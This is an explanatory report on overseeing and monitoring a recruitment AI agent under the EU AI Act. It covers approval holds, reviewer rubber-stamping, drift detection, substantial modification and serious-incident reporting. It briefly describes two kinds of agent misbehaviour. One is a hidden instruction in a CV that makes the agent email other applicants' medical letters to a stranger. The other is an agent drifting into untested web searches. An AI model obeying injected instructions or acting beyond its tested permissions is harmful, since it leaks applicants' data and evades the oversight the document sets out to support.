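| What it can prevent | The harmful action itself | Further harm of the same kind | Repetition in later months |
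| Main weakness | Work waits, and reviewers tire | One person cannot follow every step | Some harm is already permanent |
| Suitable use | Rejection emails | A large batch of new scores | Routine lookups |

A recruiter can't realistically supervise each of this agent's steps live. The agent makes 24,000 tool calls in about 176 working hours, so she would have to follow about 136 an hour, or more than two a minute. She can monitor totals and alerts instead, and stop the agent if, for example, the number of rejections suddenly doubles.

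A person should approve an action before it takes effect if it would seriously affect someone and nobody could undo it. The employer can cancel a calendar entry or correct a wrong score before anyone uses it, but a rejected applicant may have accepted another job by the time the employer apologises. In November 2026, the EU's scientific and ethics advisers took a similar view of whole systems. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* recommends stronger testing and human oversight for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse.

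Approval also helps only if the reviewer has the information to notice the error. If the recruiter had seen only the score and the draft email for application 417, she would probably have approved the rejection. She needed to see the original CV beside the text the parser returned.

An employer can make some actions easier to reverse. If the software waits 48 hours before sending rejections, a recruiter can review a sample and withdraw the whole batch if she finds a fault. Applicants wait two days longer, but the delay can spare them a mistaken rejection.

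Article 22 of the GDPR generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them if it is based solely on automated processing. Nannini and colleagues list it among the rules that apply to recruitment agents. Unless an exception applies, a person must take a real part in each rejection, and clicking "approve" on the agent's decision would probably not be enough. If 1,500 of the month's 2,000 applicants are rejected and each case takes three minutes, that is 75 hours of work. The policy check can put doubtful cases at the top of the queue, but it cannot replace the recruiter's decision.

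### Evidence for each action or accountability by design

*Article 14 at runtime* (Sirkkavaara, 2026) started a debate on the European Commission's Futurium forum about whether an organisation must show effective oversight for every action or only that it designed the system and its permissions responsibly. Sirkkavaara argues that an agent causes harm one tool call at a time, so the system needs a recorded decision to allow, review or deny each consequential action. For example, an agent might read data, export them and then delete the originals. Each call could pass a test before release, and only a check on the sequence would reveal the danger. Sirkkavaara also promotes Vaara, an open-source tool that records such decisions.

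Remy Wehrung replied that the more basic question is why anyone gave the agent all three permissions. People decide what an agent may do and should have to justify those decisions beforehand. Wehrung also warned that supervising every step could become a system of permanent prior authorisation, and pointed out that nobody regulates banks by reviewing each employee's keystrokes. Sirkkavaara answered that banks do score every transaction automatically and pass only a small share to people. Without records of what the agent did, an authority would have to trust the company's account of its design.

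By the end of the exchange, both accepted that an organisation needs design accountability and records from operation. They still differ on what Article 14 requires, but Wehrung's reading fits the text better. The article covers how providers design a system and does not mention a decision or a record for each action. Mahale notes that the Act attributes failures to whole systems, and that its only use of the word "step" in this context concerns development.

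Sirkkavaara has the stronger argument about proof, though. Suppose the agent vendor states in its technical documentation that recruiters can reverse any rejection. An authority can test whether the reversal function works, but it needs records of individual cases to find out whether recruiters ever used it. The vendor has to log the agent's actions anyway, so adding the outcome of each check takes little extra work. These records alone don't fulfil the duty. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* treats even a well-structured record as one input to assessing oversight.

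### A minimum record of human review

Ordinary agent logs leave out much of what someone assessing oversight would want to know. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found that a tool history may record that a message was sent but not which request authorised the recipient or who can retract the message.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a minimum record of how people and an AI system worked together. It has six elements, and the paper illustrates them with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case about wrong information from an airline's chatbot. For a rejection that the page check held, the record could look like this:

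| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Transfer of authority | The software held the rejection at 10:02, and recruiter R-08 took over at 10:40 |
| Declared and observed role | The instructions describe the agent as an adviser, and here a person decided |
| Oversight checkpoint | R-08 opened both pages of the CV and the job requirements, and could approve, change or refuse |
| Signs of shared understanding | The screen showed that the agent had read only one of two pages |
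| Repair | R-08 had the agent score the complete CV |
| Owner of the final decision | R-08 invited the applicant at 10:46 |

The checkpoint is the most useful entry for judging oversight. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, another Futurium post, asks whether an organisation could show six months later what a reviewer had in front of her, including the confidence score and the model version. The software can capture this automatically by recording which documents the reviewer opened and which version of the screen she used. It should also prompt her for a short reason. A fixed list makes reasons easier to count, but a recruiter in a hurry will tend to choose the first one.

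An employer could reasonably keep the full record for held and reversed actions and a shorter one for everything else.

### How much work false holds create

A false hold occurs when the check stops an action that has nothing wrong with it. If the check wrongly holds 1 per cent of the agent's 24,000 monthly calls, recruiters have 240 needless reviews a month, which take 12 hours at three minutes each. At 5 per cent, they have 1,200 needless reviews, which take 60 hours.

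An employer can easily reach a rate of 5 per cent by accident, because each rule looks harmless when it is added. If ten rules each hold 0.5 per cent of calls by mistake, and do so independently, the combined rate is 1 − 0.995^10, or about 4.9 per cent.

Many applicants would notice the delay, because each application involves 12 calls. If 1 per cent of calls were held needlessly, about 11 per cent of applications would have at least one needless hold (1 − 0.99^12). At 5 per cent of calls, the share would be 46 per cent, or about 920 of the month's 2,000 applications.

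The employer can reduce the load most easily by holding fewer kinds of action. Reading the job requirements harms nobody. If the check can hold only the score and the email, it covers 4,000 calls a month:

| False-hold rate | All 24,000 calls | Scores and emails only |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 240 reviews, 12 hours | 40 reviews, 2 hours |
| 5% | 1,200 reviews, 60 hours | 200 reviews, 10 hours |

The employer should make an exception for reads of sensitive material, such as a medical letter. For other reads, the check can still block a forbidden source automatically, without taking a recruiter's time.

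Published false-alarm rates may not be measured per call. The 16 per cent in the C-Trace test, for example, is a share of conversations. If a check wrongly stopped 16 per cent of applications, recruiters would spend 16 hours a month on 320 cases.

### Recognising rubber-stamping

False holds encourage reviewers to rubber-stamp actions, meaning to approve them without examining them. The faulty parser affects about 100 applications a month, so with 240 false holds about 29 per cent of all holds are justified. Once the supplier repairs the parser, almost none are. A recruiter who has released 240 harmless emails in a row will expect the next one to be harmless too. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues therefore advise organisations to monitor the false-review rate, the waiting time, the reviewers' workload and the most common reasons for holds. Kaptein and colleagues go further and argue that sending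 every action to a person would satisfy the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose.

Short approval times can be an early sign that reviewers are approving actions without checking them. The employer can time a few people as they carefully open a CV and compare it with the agent's summary. If this takes at least 40 seconds and half the approvals take less than ten, reviewers cannot have made the comparison in those cases. The employer should look at each kind of hold separately, because a recruiter can safely dismiss a duplicate email in five seconds. Long approval times are weak evidence of careful review, since the screen may have been open during lunch.

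The override rate is the share of held actions that reviewers change or refuse. A rate of zero could mean that the agent made no mistakes or that reviewers didn't look for them. To find out which, a second recruiter can reread a random sample without knowing the first decision. Suppose the sample indicates that about 3 per cent of the held emails were wrong. A careful reviewer should find about seven wrong emails among 240. If errors are independent, the chance that all 240 were correct is 0.97^240, or less than one in a thousand, so a reviewer who overturned none of them almost certainly missed errors.

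A high override rate needs investigation too. The agent may be performing badly, or the recruiter may be replacing its sound decisions with her own preferences. Comparing her recorded reasons with the CVs should help to show which.

The employer can also put invented applications with known errors in the queue. AESIA's guide lists "forced error" among its awareness measures. If recruiters catch 18 of 20 planted errors one month and 9 of 20 the next, their attention has probably slipped, even if their approval times have not changed. The software must keep the invented applications separate from real ones, and the employer should tell recruiters about the tests. If the results are poor, the employer should first reduce the number of false holds or give reviewers more time, because reminding them to concentrate does not make the queue more manageable.

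## Monitoring behaviour and recognising a substantial modification

A recruiter who opens a held email can judge that application, but she can't tell whether the agent now refers more cases to her than it did in the spring, or invites fewer people who trained abroad. These changes show up only in totals over hundreds of applications, so the vendor and the employer also have to monitor the agent's behaviour over time. If that behaviour has changed enough, the AI Act may require a new conformity assessment.

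### Who has to monitor

Article 72 requires the agent vendor, as provider, to set up and document a post-market monitoring system proportionate to the technology and its risks. The vendor must actively collect and analyse data on the agent's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether the agent still meets the high-risk requirements. Where relevant, the analysis must also cover interaction with other AI systems, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*. For the recruitment agent, those systems include the scheduling sub-agent.

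Article 26(5) separately requires the employer to monitor the agent's operation according to the vendor's instructions and to inform the vendor where relevant. If the employer has reason to think the agent may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must tell the vendor and the authority without undue delay and suspend use. The employer therefore has to decide in advance which findings justify informing the vendor and which justify suspending use.

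The vendor's customers hold much of the data it needs. Article 72 allows for data from deployers, but Article 26(5) does not clearly oblige an employer to send weekly figures when nothing seems wrong. The vendor should therefore require these figures in the contract.

In the AI RMF, MEASURE 2.4 covers monitoring in production, and MANAGE 4.1 calls for a post-deployment monitoring plan. The plan includes ways to collect input from users and arrangements for appeals, overrides, incident response, recovery, decommissioning and change management. Article 72 does not mention appeals, but a vendor should still treat them as monitoring data, because a rejected applicant may be the first person to notice a fault.

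The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the provider's monitoring plan by 2 February 2026. The 2026 amendment removed that power, and the new Article 72(3) instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. Recital 41 of the amendment describes the template as voluntary and lists flexibility for providers as one reason for the change (European Union). Some online copies of the Act, including Mishcon de Reya's, still show the old Article 72(3).

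The guidance does not appear to have been published yet. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, as reposted by the European Office of Cyprus, lists it among the Commission's planned guidelines, along with guidelines on substantial modification. If the Commission uses all the time it has, recruitment vendors will see the template three months before their duties start. The monitoring plan is still compulsory and belongs in the technical documentation, so a vendor has to write it before the conformity assessment.

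### What NIST learned about monitoring in practice

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025: one for federal agencies, one for invited outside experts and a larger one with 157 attendees. About 200 people from outside government took part. In the resulting report, NIST AI 800-4 of March 2026, Rao and colleagues combined notes from these workshops with excerpts from 87 papers and sorted the material into six categories. The examples in the last column apply them to recruitment:

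| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of applications the agent refers to a recruiter |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Failed calls to the calendar |
| Human factors | Is the output good, and is the system transparent to people? | Rejections that recruiters overturn |
| Security | Can attackers exploit or misuse the system? | CVs with hidden instructions to the agent |
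| Compliance | Does the system follow laws, standards and guidelines? | Applications scored before the applicant received a notice |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | The same people rejected by every employer that uses the agent |

The most basic complaint was the lack of trusted standards to monitor against. One attendee said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Attendees also wanted guidance on how to set a baseline, how far a measure may move before someone acts, and what to do when they find an anomaly.

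Drift is hard to detect partly because the correct answers become known late or never. An employer can eventually find out whether the people it hired were good at payroll, but it never finds out about those it rejected. Having a second recruiter reread a sample of rejections is an imperfect and costly substitute. Attendees repeatedly mentioned cost, especially for long agent tasks, and some organisations may skip monitoring because of it.

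Attendees also asked who should monitor, who should fix the problems monitoring finds, and how monitoring differs from an audit. For high-risk systems in the EU, Articles 72 and 26(5) partly settle who should monitor, but they don't specify who investigates when one employer's figures look abnormal and the vendor's look normal.

The report is better evidence of which problems exist than of how common they are. Its quotations come from notes, because NIST did not record the workshops, and the literature review stops in June 2025, before many of today's agents appeared.

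Compliance monitoring made up a smaller share of the material than most other categories. Rao and colleagues do not explain why, but their method probably contributed. They selected papers that described real monitoring or advanced the science of measurement, which would leave out most legal analysis. About 84 of the 157 people at the large workshop described themselves as academic researchers. The EU's high-risk duties also did not yet apply in spring 2025. The categories overlap as well, so a test for unequal treatment of applicants could count as functionality even if it is run for legal reasons.

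Rao and colleagues also noticed that people who discussed compliance were mostly unsure what to monitor, whereas on functionality they wanted better methods. One attendee asked how anybody could trust a company's internal compliance monitoring after so many compliance failures. This distrust is a good reason to let an outsider see the measures and thresholds as well as the results.

### Building a monitoring plan

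A monitoring plan needs measures, a baseline for each one, a threshold and a response. The choice of measures matters most, and teams may be tempted to use whatever the software already counts.

For example, suppose the recruitment agent normally rejects 75 per cent of applicants, and the parser fault of 1 March affects one application in twenty. If the agent rejects everyone affected, including the quarter it would otherwise have invited, the overall rejection rate rises by 1.25 percentage points. With 500 applications a week, chance alone typically moves the weekly rate by about 1.9 points, so nobody would notice the rise. Even the average over all six months would be only about 3.2 standard errors above normal. However, the number of files with missing pages would jump from perhaps one a week to 25.

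The baseline has to come from a period when somebody checked that the agent worked well. If the employer had used March to May as its baseline, the fault would have counted as normal. The vendor should also compare the baseline with the conformity assessment results, because a large gap means the tests did not resemble the real work.

Part of the employer's plan could look like this:

| Measure | Baseline | Alarm | First response | Owner |
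|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications referred to a recruiter | 5% | Below 2.1% or above 7.9% in a week | Split the figure by post, day and version | Head of recruitment |
| Files with missing pages | 1 a week | 6 in a week | Hold all rejections and call the vendor | Vendor's engineering lead |
| Rejections overturned by recruiters | 3% | Above 5.6% in a week | Have a second recruiter reread 30 cases | Head of recruitment |
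| Gap in invitations between applicants trained at home and abroad | 2 points | Above 9 points over four weeks | Stop automatic scoring until someone finds the cause | Head of recruitment |

The last measure covers four weeks because only about 100 applicants a week trained abroad. In a single week the gap would have to grow by nearly 15 points to stand out from chance, but over four weeks about 7 points is enough.

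The vendor can detect smaller changes by pooling data across employers. With ten similar employers and 5,000 applications a week in total, a change of 0.9 points in the referral rate is three standard errors. But if the rate rises from 5 to 8 per cent at only one employer, the pooled rate rises by 0.3 points, which is about one standard error and looks like noise. The vendor and the employer therefore need to run separate checks.

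### Working through one alarm

The agent normally refers 5 per cent of applications to a recruiter because it is unsure about them. In one week in May 2028 it refers 40 of 500, or 8 per cent. The standard error, which measures how much the rate would vary by chance, is:

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 500) = 0.0097, or about 0.97 percentage points

The rate is 3 points, or about 3.1 standard errors, above the baseline. If nothing had changed, 40 or more referrals would occur in about one week in 370, or once every seven years.

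This calculation treats the 5 per cent as exact. If the employer estimated it from four weeks, or 2,000 applications, the baseline has a standard error of about 0.5 points, and the May figure is about 2.8 standard errors above it. The formula also treats applications as independent, although those for one post tend to arrive together and raise the same doubts. If the weekly rate has had a standard deviation of 1.5 points in the past, a 3-point rise is two standard deviations and much less unusual. Once the employer has a few months of figures, it should use the variation it has observed.

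The alarm shows that something has probably changed, but it may not be the agent. The head of recruitment splits the 40 referrals by post. Eighteen are for a warehouse job that opened on Monday, drew 60 applicants and requires a forklift licence that the agent cannot verify. The other posts account for 22 referrals from 440 applications, or 5 per cent. The agent is behaving as it did before, but it is now handling a new kind of job. She records the finding and asks the vendor whether the agent can check licences.

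Suppose instead that referrals had risen for every post from Wednesday. The next step would be to look for a change of model, instructions, tools or policy on that day, and to test the agent on applications that haven't changed. The vendor can keep 200 invented applications for this purpose and run each five times. If the agent referred the application in 50 of these 1,000 runs in April and does so in 80 now, different applicants cannot explain the increase, because the applications are the same.

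A fall in the rate deserves the same attention. If the agent referred only 2 per cent of applications, the recruiters might welcome the lighter workload, but the agent would be deciding cases that it used to refer as doubtful.

### The cost of watching many measures

One measure with a strict threshold seldom raises a false alarm, but adding measures or loosening the threshold produces more of them. Checking twenty measures weekly means 1,040 checks a year. When nothing has changed, a measure lands more than two standard errors from its baseline about 4.6 per cent of the time, so a threshold of two standard errors produces about 47 false alarms a year. At three standard errors, the probability is 0.27 per cent and there are about three false alarms a year. If each investigation takes four hours, false alarms take up 188 hours a year at the first threshold and 12 at the second.

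The stricter threshold misses more. The last column below gives the chance of noticing a lasting rise in referrals from 5 to 8 per cent:

| Alarm rule | False alarms a year | Noticed within two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard errors in one week | 47 | 97% |
| Three standard errors in one week | 3 | 77% |
| Two standard errors, same direction, two weeks running | 1 | 67% |

An employer can use different rules for different measures. It can accept frequent false alarms on a measure such as missing pages, where a fault does immediate and permanent harm and an engineer can check each alarm in minutes. For the referral rate, waiting another week does little harm. If several measures depend on the same data, the expected number of false alarms stays the same, but they arrive together and look like stronger evidence than they are.

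### Slow drift

Behavioural drift can be too slow for a weekly alarm to catch promptly. If the referral rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, it takes 29 weeks to reach the weekly threshold of 7.9 per cent. An average over the latest four weeks varies less, so its threshold can be set at 6.5 per cent, which the average reaches in about 16 weeks. Both measures have to be compared with the original baseline. If the employer updated the baseline every month, each month would look almost like the one before, and the alarm might never go off.

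Rath's study of multi-agent systems, cited by Nannini and colleagues, introduced a combined measure of drift called the Agent Stability Index and distinguished semantic, coordination and behavioural drift. In recruitment, these might correspond to a gradual change in how the agent reads "relevant experience", more frequent failures in handovers to the scheduling sub-agent, and a new habit of searching the web. Rath uses "behavioural drift" only for the third. According to Nannini and colleagues, the study showed that degradation is measurable but not linear, and that current monitoring is not designed to detect it.

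An engineer can use an index like this to decide where to start looking, but it has limited legal use. Two opposite changes can cancel out in a single score. An agent can also be stable but consistently unfair, or become less stable because the vendor has corrected a fault. The vendor would still have to find out whether the change affects compliance with a requirement of the Act.

In *TRACE*, Pathak (2026) measured a different kind of decline in a fraud detection system that processed 50,000 transactions a day. By the day of an audit, standard explanation tools could not adequately explain 23 per cent of the system's decisions, although its accuracy had stayed at 98.46 per cent. Pathak fitted a straight line to this share, rising by 0.8 percentage points a week, and argues that it predicted the problem six months ahead. But a line with that slope would have to start the year at minus 15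 per cent to reach the 25 per cent limit in week 50, so it cannot describe the whole year. The system was also a conventional neural network, not an agent. An employer could still usefully plot its own measures over time, because a steady trend can give a warning while every weekly value is acceptable.

### When a change is a substantial modification

Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and the change either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The 2026 amendment did not change this definition. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment for a substantially modified system, even if the current customer continues to use it.

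A statistical alarm therefore does not establish whether a substantial modification has occurred. Referrals could double without affecting compliance with any requirement. A change in the treatment of 20 disabled applicants could matter a great deal but be too small to trigger an alarm.

The vendor of a recruitment agent carries out the conformity assessment itself, so it also decides how much change to foresee. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes the breadth of the initial assessment as a strategic choice that determines who bears the burden of reassessment later. A vendor can't just declare that it foresees every change, because it would then have to show that the agent complies after any of them.

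Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases, the first of which is adaptation that the provider foresaw. For example, the recruitment agent may open certificates first for a payroll post and references first for a management post. If the vendor tested the agent on both, this variation is part of the system the vendor assessed.

The second is continued learning. Suppose the agent saves recruiters' corrections and uses them as examples for later applications. Under Article 43(4), changes to a learning system are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. If the vendor neither foresaw nor tested the learning, Nannini and colleagues treat any resulting change in behaviour as a possible substantial modification. They also want the provider to document how human oversight influences the learning. This matters in recruitment because a recruiter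 who repeatedly turns down people with foreign certificates would train the agent to do the same.

Unforeseen drift is the hardest case because nobody decided to change anything. An agent may find new ways to combine its tools, or accumulate notes that gradually alter its decisions. The recruitment agent might start searching the web for every applicant with a borderline score, although the vendor tested web search only for checking certificates.

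Nannini and colleagues trace the difficulty to EU product law. The Commission's Blue Guide, its non-binding handbook on product rules, treats a software change as a substantial modification if it alters the product's functions or performance in a way the initial risk assessment did not anticipate, if it changes the hazard or raises the risk, and if someone then makes the product available or puts it into service. This test suits an update released on a particular date, but drift may have no such date and doesn't involve anyone supplying the product again. For high-risk AI systems, the lack of a new supply is not a problem, because Article 43(4) doesn't require one. The lack of a date still is, and the vendor can deal with it only by choosing a date on which the accumulated drift counts as a change.

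Schnurr's example of a retailer shows how uncertain even deliberate changes can be. The retailer buys a system that its vendor assessed for ranking outside candidates for entry-level shop jobs:

| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses it to judge staff for promotion, adds attendance data and has it analyse candidates' videos | Likely, if the initial assessment did not anticipate this |
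| The retailer uses it for every job it advertises | Unclear |
| The retailer retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications | Unclear, because results may shift between groups |
| The retailer changes the weights and lowers the cut-off in the vendor's own settings | Unclear, because the risk may shift although the code has not |
| The vendor replaces the underlying model, which significantly affects accuracy | Depends on what the initial assessment anticipated |

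Some of these cases seem easier than Schnurr suggests. The vendor assessed the system for entry-level jobs, so using it to choose managers alters the assessed purpose. Lowering the cut-off does not seem to be a substantial modification, because a vendor that lets customers lower it has foreseen that they will and should have tested the range it offers. Retraining is harder to classify, and the answer probably depends on whether the vendor set limits on the results in advance.

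### Snapshots of the agent's state

To decide whether the agent has changed, the vendor needs a record of its earlier state. Nannini and colleagues recommend storing versioned snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and policies at set intervals. They argue that without these snapshots, a provider cannot distinguish drift from ordinary variation between runs and cannot measure substantial modification.

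The event log already records the versions of the model, instructions, tools and policy. A snapshot of the recruitment agent would add the model's settings, the full instructions and job requirements, the tools' permissions, the policy check's rules and everything in the agent's memory.

The software takes a snapshot every week and at every known change, and each entry in the event log refers to the snapshot current at the time. When an alarm goes off, the vendor can restore the snapshot from April, run the 200 invented applications on it and on the current version, and compare the results. If they differ, the vendor can change one component at a time until it finds the one responsible.

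Running each application five times takes about 12,000 tool calls per version, which is half the agent's normal monthly total. The vendor will therefore probably run the full comparison only for alarms and planned updates, and run a dozen applications daily. The tests also need a dummy email account and calendar, so that the agent doesn't book real recruiters for interviews with fictitious applicants.

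Some parts of the state cannot be restored. The model company may have withdrawn the April version, and web pages change. When the vendor has to delete an applicant's data from the agent's memory, it also has to delete the data from old snapshots, so the restored agent no longer exactly matches the one that ran in April. An agent that clears its memory after each application avoids most of this.

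### Can an agent with untraceable drift comply?

Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers cannot currently place high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift on the EU market. A provider must show that its agent stays within the range of behaviour that the provider assessed. A provider that cannot detect when the agent leaves that range cannot show that oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and post-market monitoring meet the Act's requirements. Nannini and colleagues wrote this in April 2026 and described the requirements as already binding. But after the postponement, the argument applies to recruitment agents from December 2027.

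The best reply is that a provider need not trace drift if it limits what drift can do. Permissions and policy checks outside the model apply regardless of how the agent arrives at its request. If the recruitment agent can email only applicants, it cannot drift into emailing their employers. The law also leaves room for imperfect methods. Article 8 measures compliance against the generally acknowledged state of the art, and Article 72 calls for proportionate monitoring. Nannini and colleagues concede that providers cannot yet obtain the evaluation tools needed to demonstrate conformity for drift in multi-agent systems, so on this view the Act cannot be demanding that they do so.

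The reply works for the agent's actions but not for its judgement. The agent could start to mark candidates down for career gaps while using only permitted tools and sending only permitted emails. To catch this, the vendor has to measure outcomes, for example by comparing scores for pairs of invented CVs that differ only in a gap. Such a test can reveal the change without explaining it, but the vendor can then stop the agent or return to an older version, so unexplained drift is not an obstacle in itself if the vendor can detect it.

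The conclusion of Nannini and colleagues does hold for drift that the vendor cannot detect. The limits of the state of the art are a weak excuse if the vendor could have sold a simpler agent, with fixed tools and no lasting memory, whose behaviour it could measure. On this narrower reading, the Act does not exclude agents in general, but it gives vendors a strong reason to leave out features whose effects they cannot test.

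### When the model company updates its model

A new model is probably the most common large change to an agent. The model company makes this change, often for reasons unrelated to recruitment, but the agent vendor remains the provider and has to decide whether the change is substantial. Article 3(23) refers to a change to the AI system without specifying who makes it.

The exemption for continued learning offers little help, because replacing a model is not obviously learning. The vendor would do better to plan for replacements in the initial assessment. An authority could reasonably find the plan inadequate if it says only that the model may change, without describing the effects. A useful plan specifies a test and the results a new version must achieve. For example, the vendor may switch to a new version if, on a large set of test applications, the agent wrongly rejects no more than 3 per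 cent of qualified applicants overall and in each group, and requests no action that it did not request before.

The limit for each group matters because a model that improves overall can still affect compliance. Suppose wrongful rejections of qualified applicants fall from 3 to 2 per cent overall. The rate may have fallen to 1 per cent among the four-fifths who trained at home but doubled to 6 per cent among those who trained abroad, and the average would not show that increase.

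If the new version fails the test, the vendor can keep the old one, adjust the agent's instructions and test again, or carry out a new conformity assessment. It can keep the old version only as long as the model company offers it. The contract should therefore guarantee a fixed version and several months' notice of its withdrawal, and a careful vendor will have tested a second company's model in advance. If the company changes the model without renaming it, the daily run of invented applications is the vendor's main chance to notice the change before its customers do.

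Suppliers of other components can cause the same problem. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems in sequence. The first estimates the risk of surgery, and a later one uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm about a patient on the ward. The first system's provider makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients under a change plan it declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the alarm system's provider tested it with the old estimates, and its performance may now decline although nobody has changed it.

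The recruitment agent depends on its CV parser in the same way. If the supplier improves the parser so that it also extracts text from scanned references, the agent will start reading opinions about some applicants. The agent vendor then has to test its own product again.

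## Detecting and reporting serious incidents

If a change in the agent's tools or data has already harmed applicants, the agent needs retesting, and the vendor and the employer also have to decide whether the harm is a serious incident. Serious incidents must be reported to an authority within days. For the recruitment agent, these duties take practical effect on 2 December 2027, with the rest of the high-risk rules.

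### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, a serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
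- serious harm to property or the environment

Most things that go wrong with an agent lead to none of these:

| Event | Example | Report under Article 73? |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The agent books two interviews for the same hour | No |
| Near miss | A policy check holds a wrongful rejection, and a recruiter corrects it | No, because the harm never happened |
| Security breach | A thief copies CVs with a recruiter's stolen password | Not by itself, because the AI system did not malfunction |
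| Serious incident | The agent rejects applicants because of a disability | Yes |

Even a near miss can reveal a risk that the employer has to report. A security breach can become a serious incident if it happens through the agent, for example if a hidden instruction in one CV makes the agent email other applicants' medical letters to a stranger. Such a leak can qualify because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU and the GDPR exists to protect it.

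### The Commission's draft guidance

Article 73 gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on these reports. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have issued one. The draft is unfinished, and several of its lists end in placeholders.

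The passages on indirect causation in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) are its most useful for recruitment. Under the draft, an AI system counts as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without the incident or malfunction, even if the harm comes about through somebody else's decision. In one example, a recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the remaining candidates. A recruiter who clicks "approve" on an agent's rejection therefore does not break the causal chain.

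The Commission would exclude incidents caused by users' unexpected errors. A careless approval is hardly an unexpected error, even if a vendor argues otherwise, because Article 14 requires vendors to design for people who rely on a system too much.

The draft's requirement of scale is less convincing. The Commission wants reports only of breaches that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. The Act has no such threshold. It uses the word "serious" for the other three kinds of harm but not for breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission's example, a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, has no minimum number of victims either. A vendor that decided not to report because its agent had rejected only 30 disabled people would be relying on a phrase in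 a non-binding draft.

It is harder to decide whether to report the CV parser's fault. The fault was a malfunction, and some of the 600 affected applicants may have missed out on a job because of it. But if the missing pages were spread at random, nobody suffered discrimination. A lawyer could still argue that judging people on an incomplete CV breaches the GDPR's principle of accuracy. The case for a report becomes much stronger if most of the 600 belong to one protected group, such as older applicants who scan paper certificates, so somebody has to find out who they are before deciding.

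### Deadlines and when they start

| Serious incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after awareness |
| Death of a person | 10 days after awareness |
| Any other | 15 days after awareness |

These periods are maximums, and the vendor must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the agent and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. A vendor that does not yet know enough may send an incomplete initial report and complete it later. The periods are presumably in calendar days, because Article 79 uses the term "working days" for periods counted that way.

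The reporting periods in Article 73 start on the day "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. "Where applicable" probably refers to cases in which the deployer has to report the incident itself, and the Commission's draft mentions only the provider's awareness for the 15-day period. An authority could still decide that the vendor's period starts when the employer becomes aware. The vendor should therefore count from that day, and its contract should require the employer to call it within hours of learning of an incident.

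Neither the Act nor the draft defines awareness. A sensible test is whether a responsible person has facts that make a serious incident reasonably likely. If awareness began only when the lawyers finished their analysis, a company could postpone the deadline by delaying their briefing.

A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. One form is the same unlawful practice by the same company in at least three member states at once. A software vendor can easily reach this three-state threshold, because a faulty update goes to all its customers on the same day. According to the Commission's draft, the two-day reporting limit applies only if the breach is also a serious incident.

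### Who has to inform whom

Under Article 26(5), the employer must immediately report a serious incident, first to the vendor and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. This duty is separate from the employer's duty to report a risk and suspend use. The European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the vendor does not answer within 24 hours, the employer takes over the vendor's reporting duties.

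The provision on serious incidents does not mention suspension, but an agent that has just discriminated against applicants plainly presents a risk. The employer needs a plan for reviewing applications while the agent is suspended. At six minutes each, reviewing 500 applications a week would take recruiters 50 hours.

If the vendor has reason to think that the agent does not comply with the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the agent and inform the employers that use it (Article 20). If the agent presents a risk, the vendor must also investigate the causes with the employer that reported it, and inform the authority. Once the vendor has reported a serious incident, it must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action (Article 73(6)).

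A quick repair can destroy evidence. Under Article 73(6), the vendor must therefore inform the authorities before it alters the agent during an investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft counts software updates, configuration changes, edited log files and disabled monitoring tools as possible alterations. The vendor can satisfy both articles by stopping the agent, copying its complete state, telling the authority what it is about to change, and then making the repair, in that order.

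The report normally goes to the authority in the member state where the incident occurred. If the vendor does not know where that was, under the Commission's draft the report goes to the authority in the member state where the employer has its place of business. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority also informs the bodies that protect them, such as an equality body. The Commission expects vendors to respond to the authorities within 24 hours during the investigation.

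Under Article 75(1a), providers that the AI Office supervises report to it instead, by the same deadlines. Under the amendment, the AI Office then promptly forwards the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. That may not be the country where the agent rejected people, so the employer's notice may be the quickest way for the local authority to learn of the incident.

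The closest outcome in the NIST framework, MANAGE 4.3, has no deadline and involves no authority. But it calls for an organisation to document how it tracks, responds to and recovers from incidents, and to inform affected communities. Article 73, by contrast, does not require anyone to tell a rejected applicant what happened.

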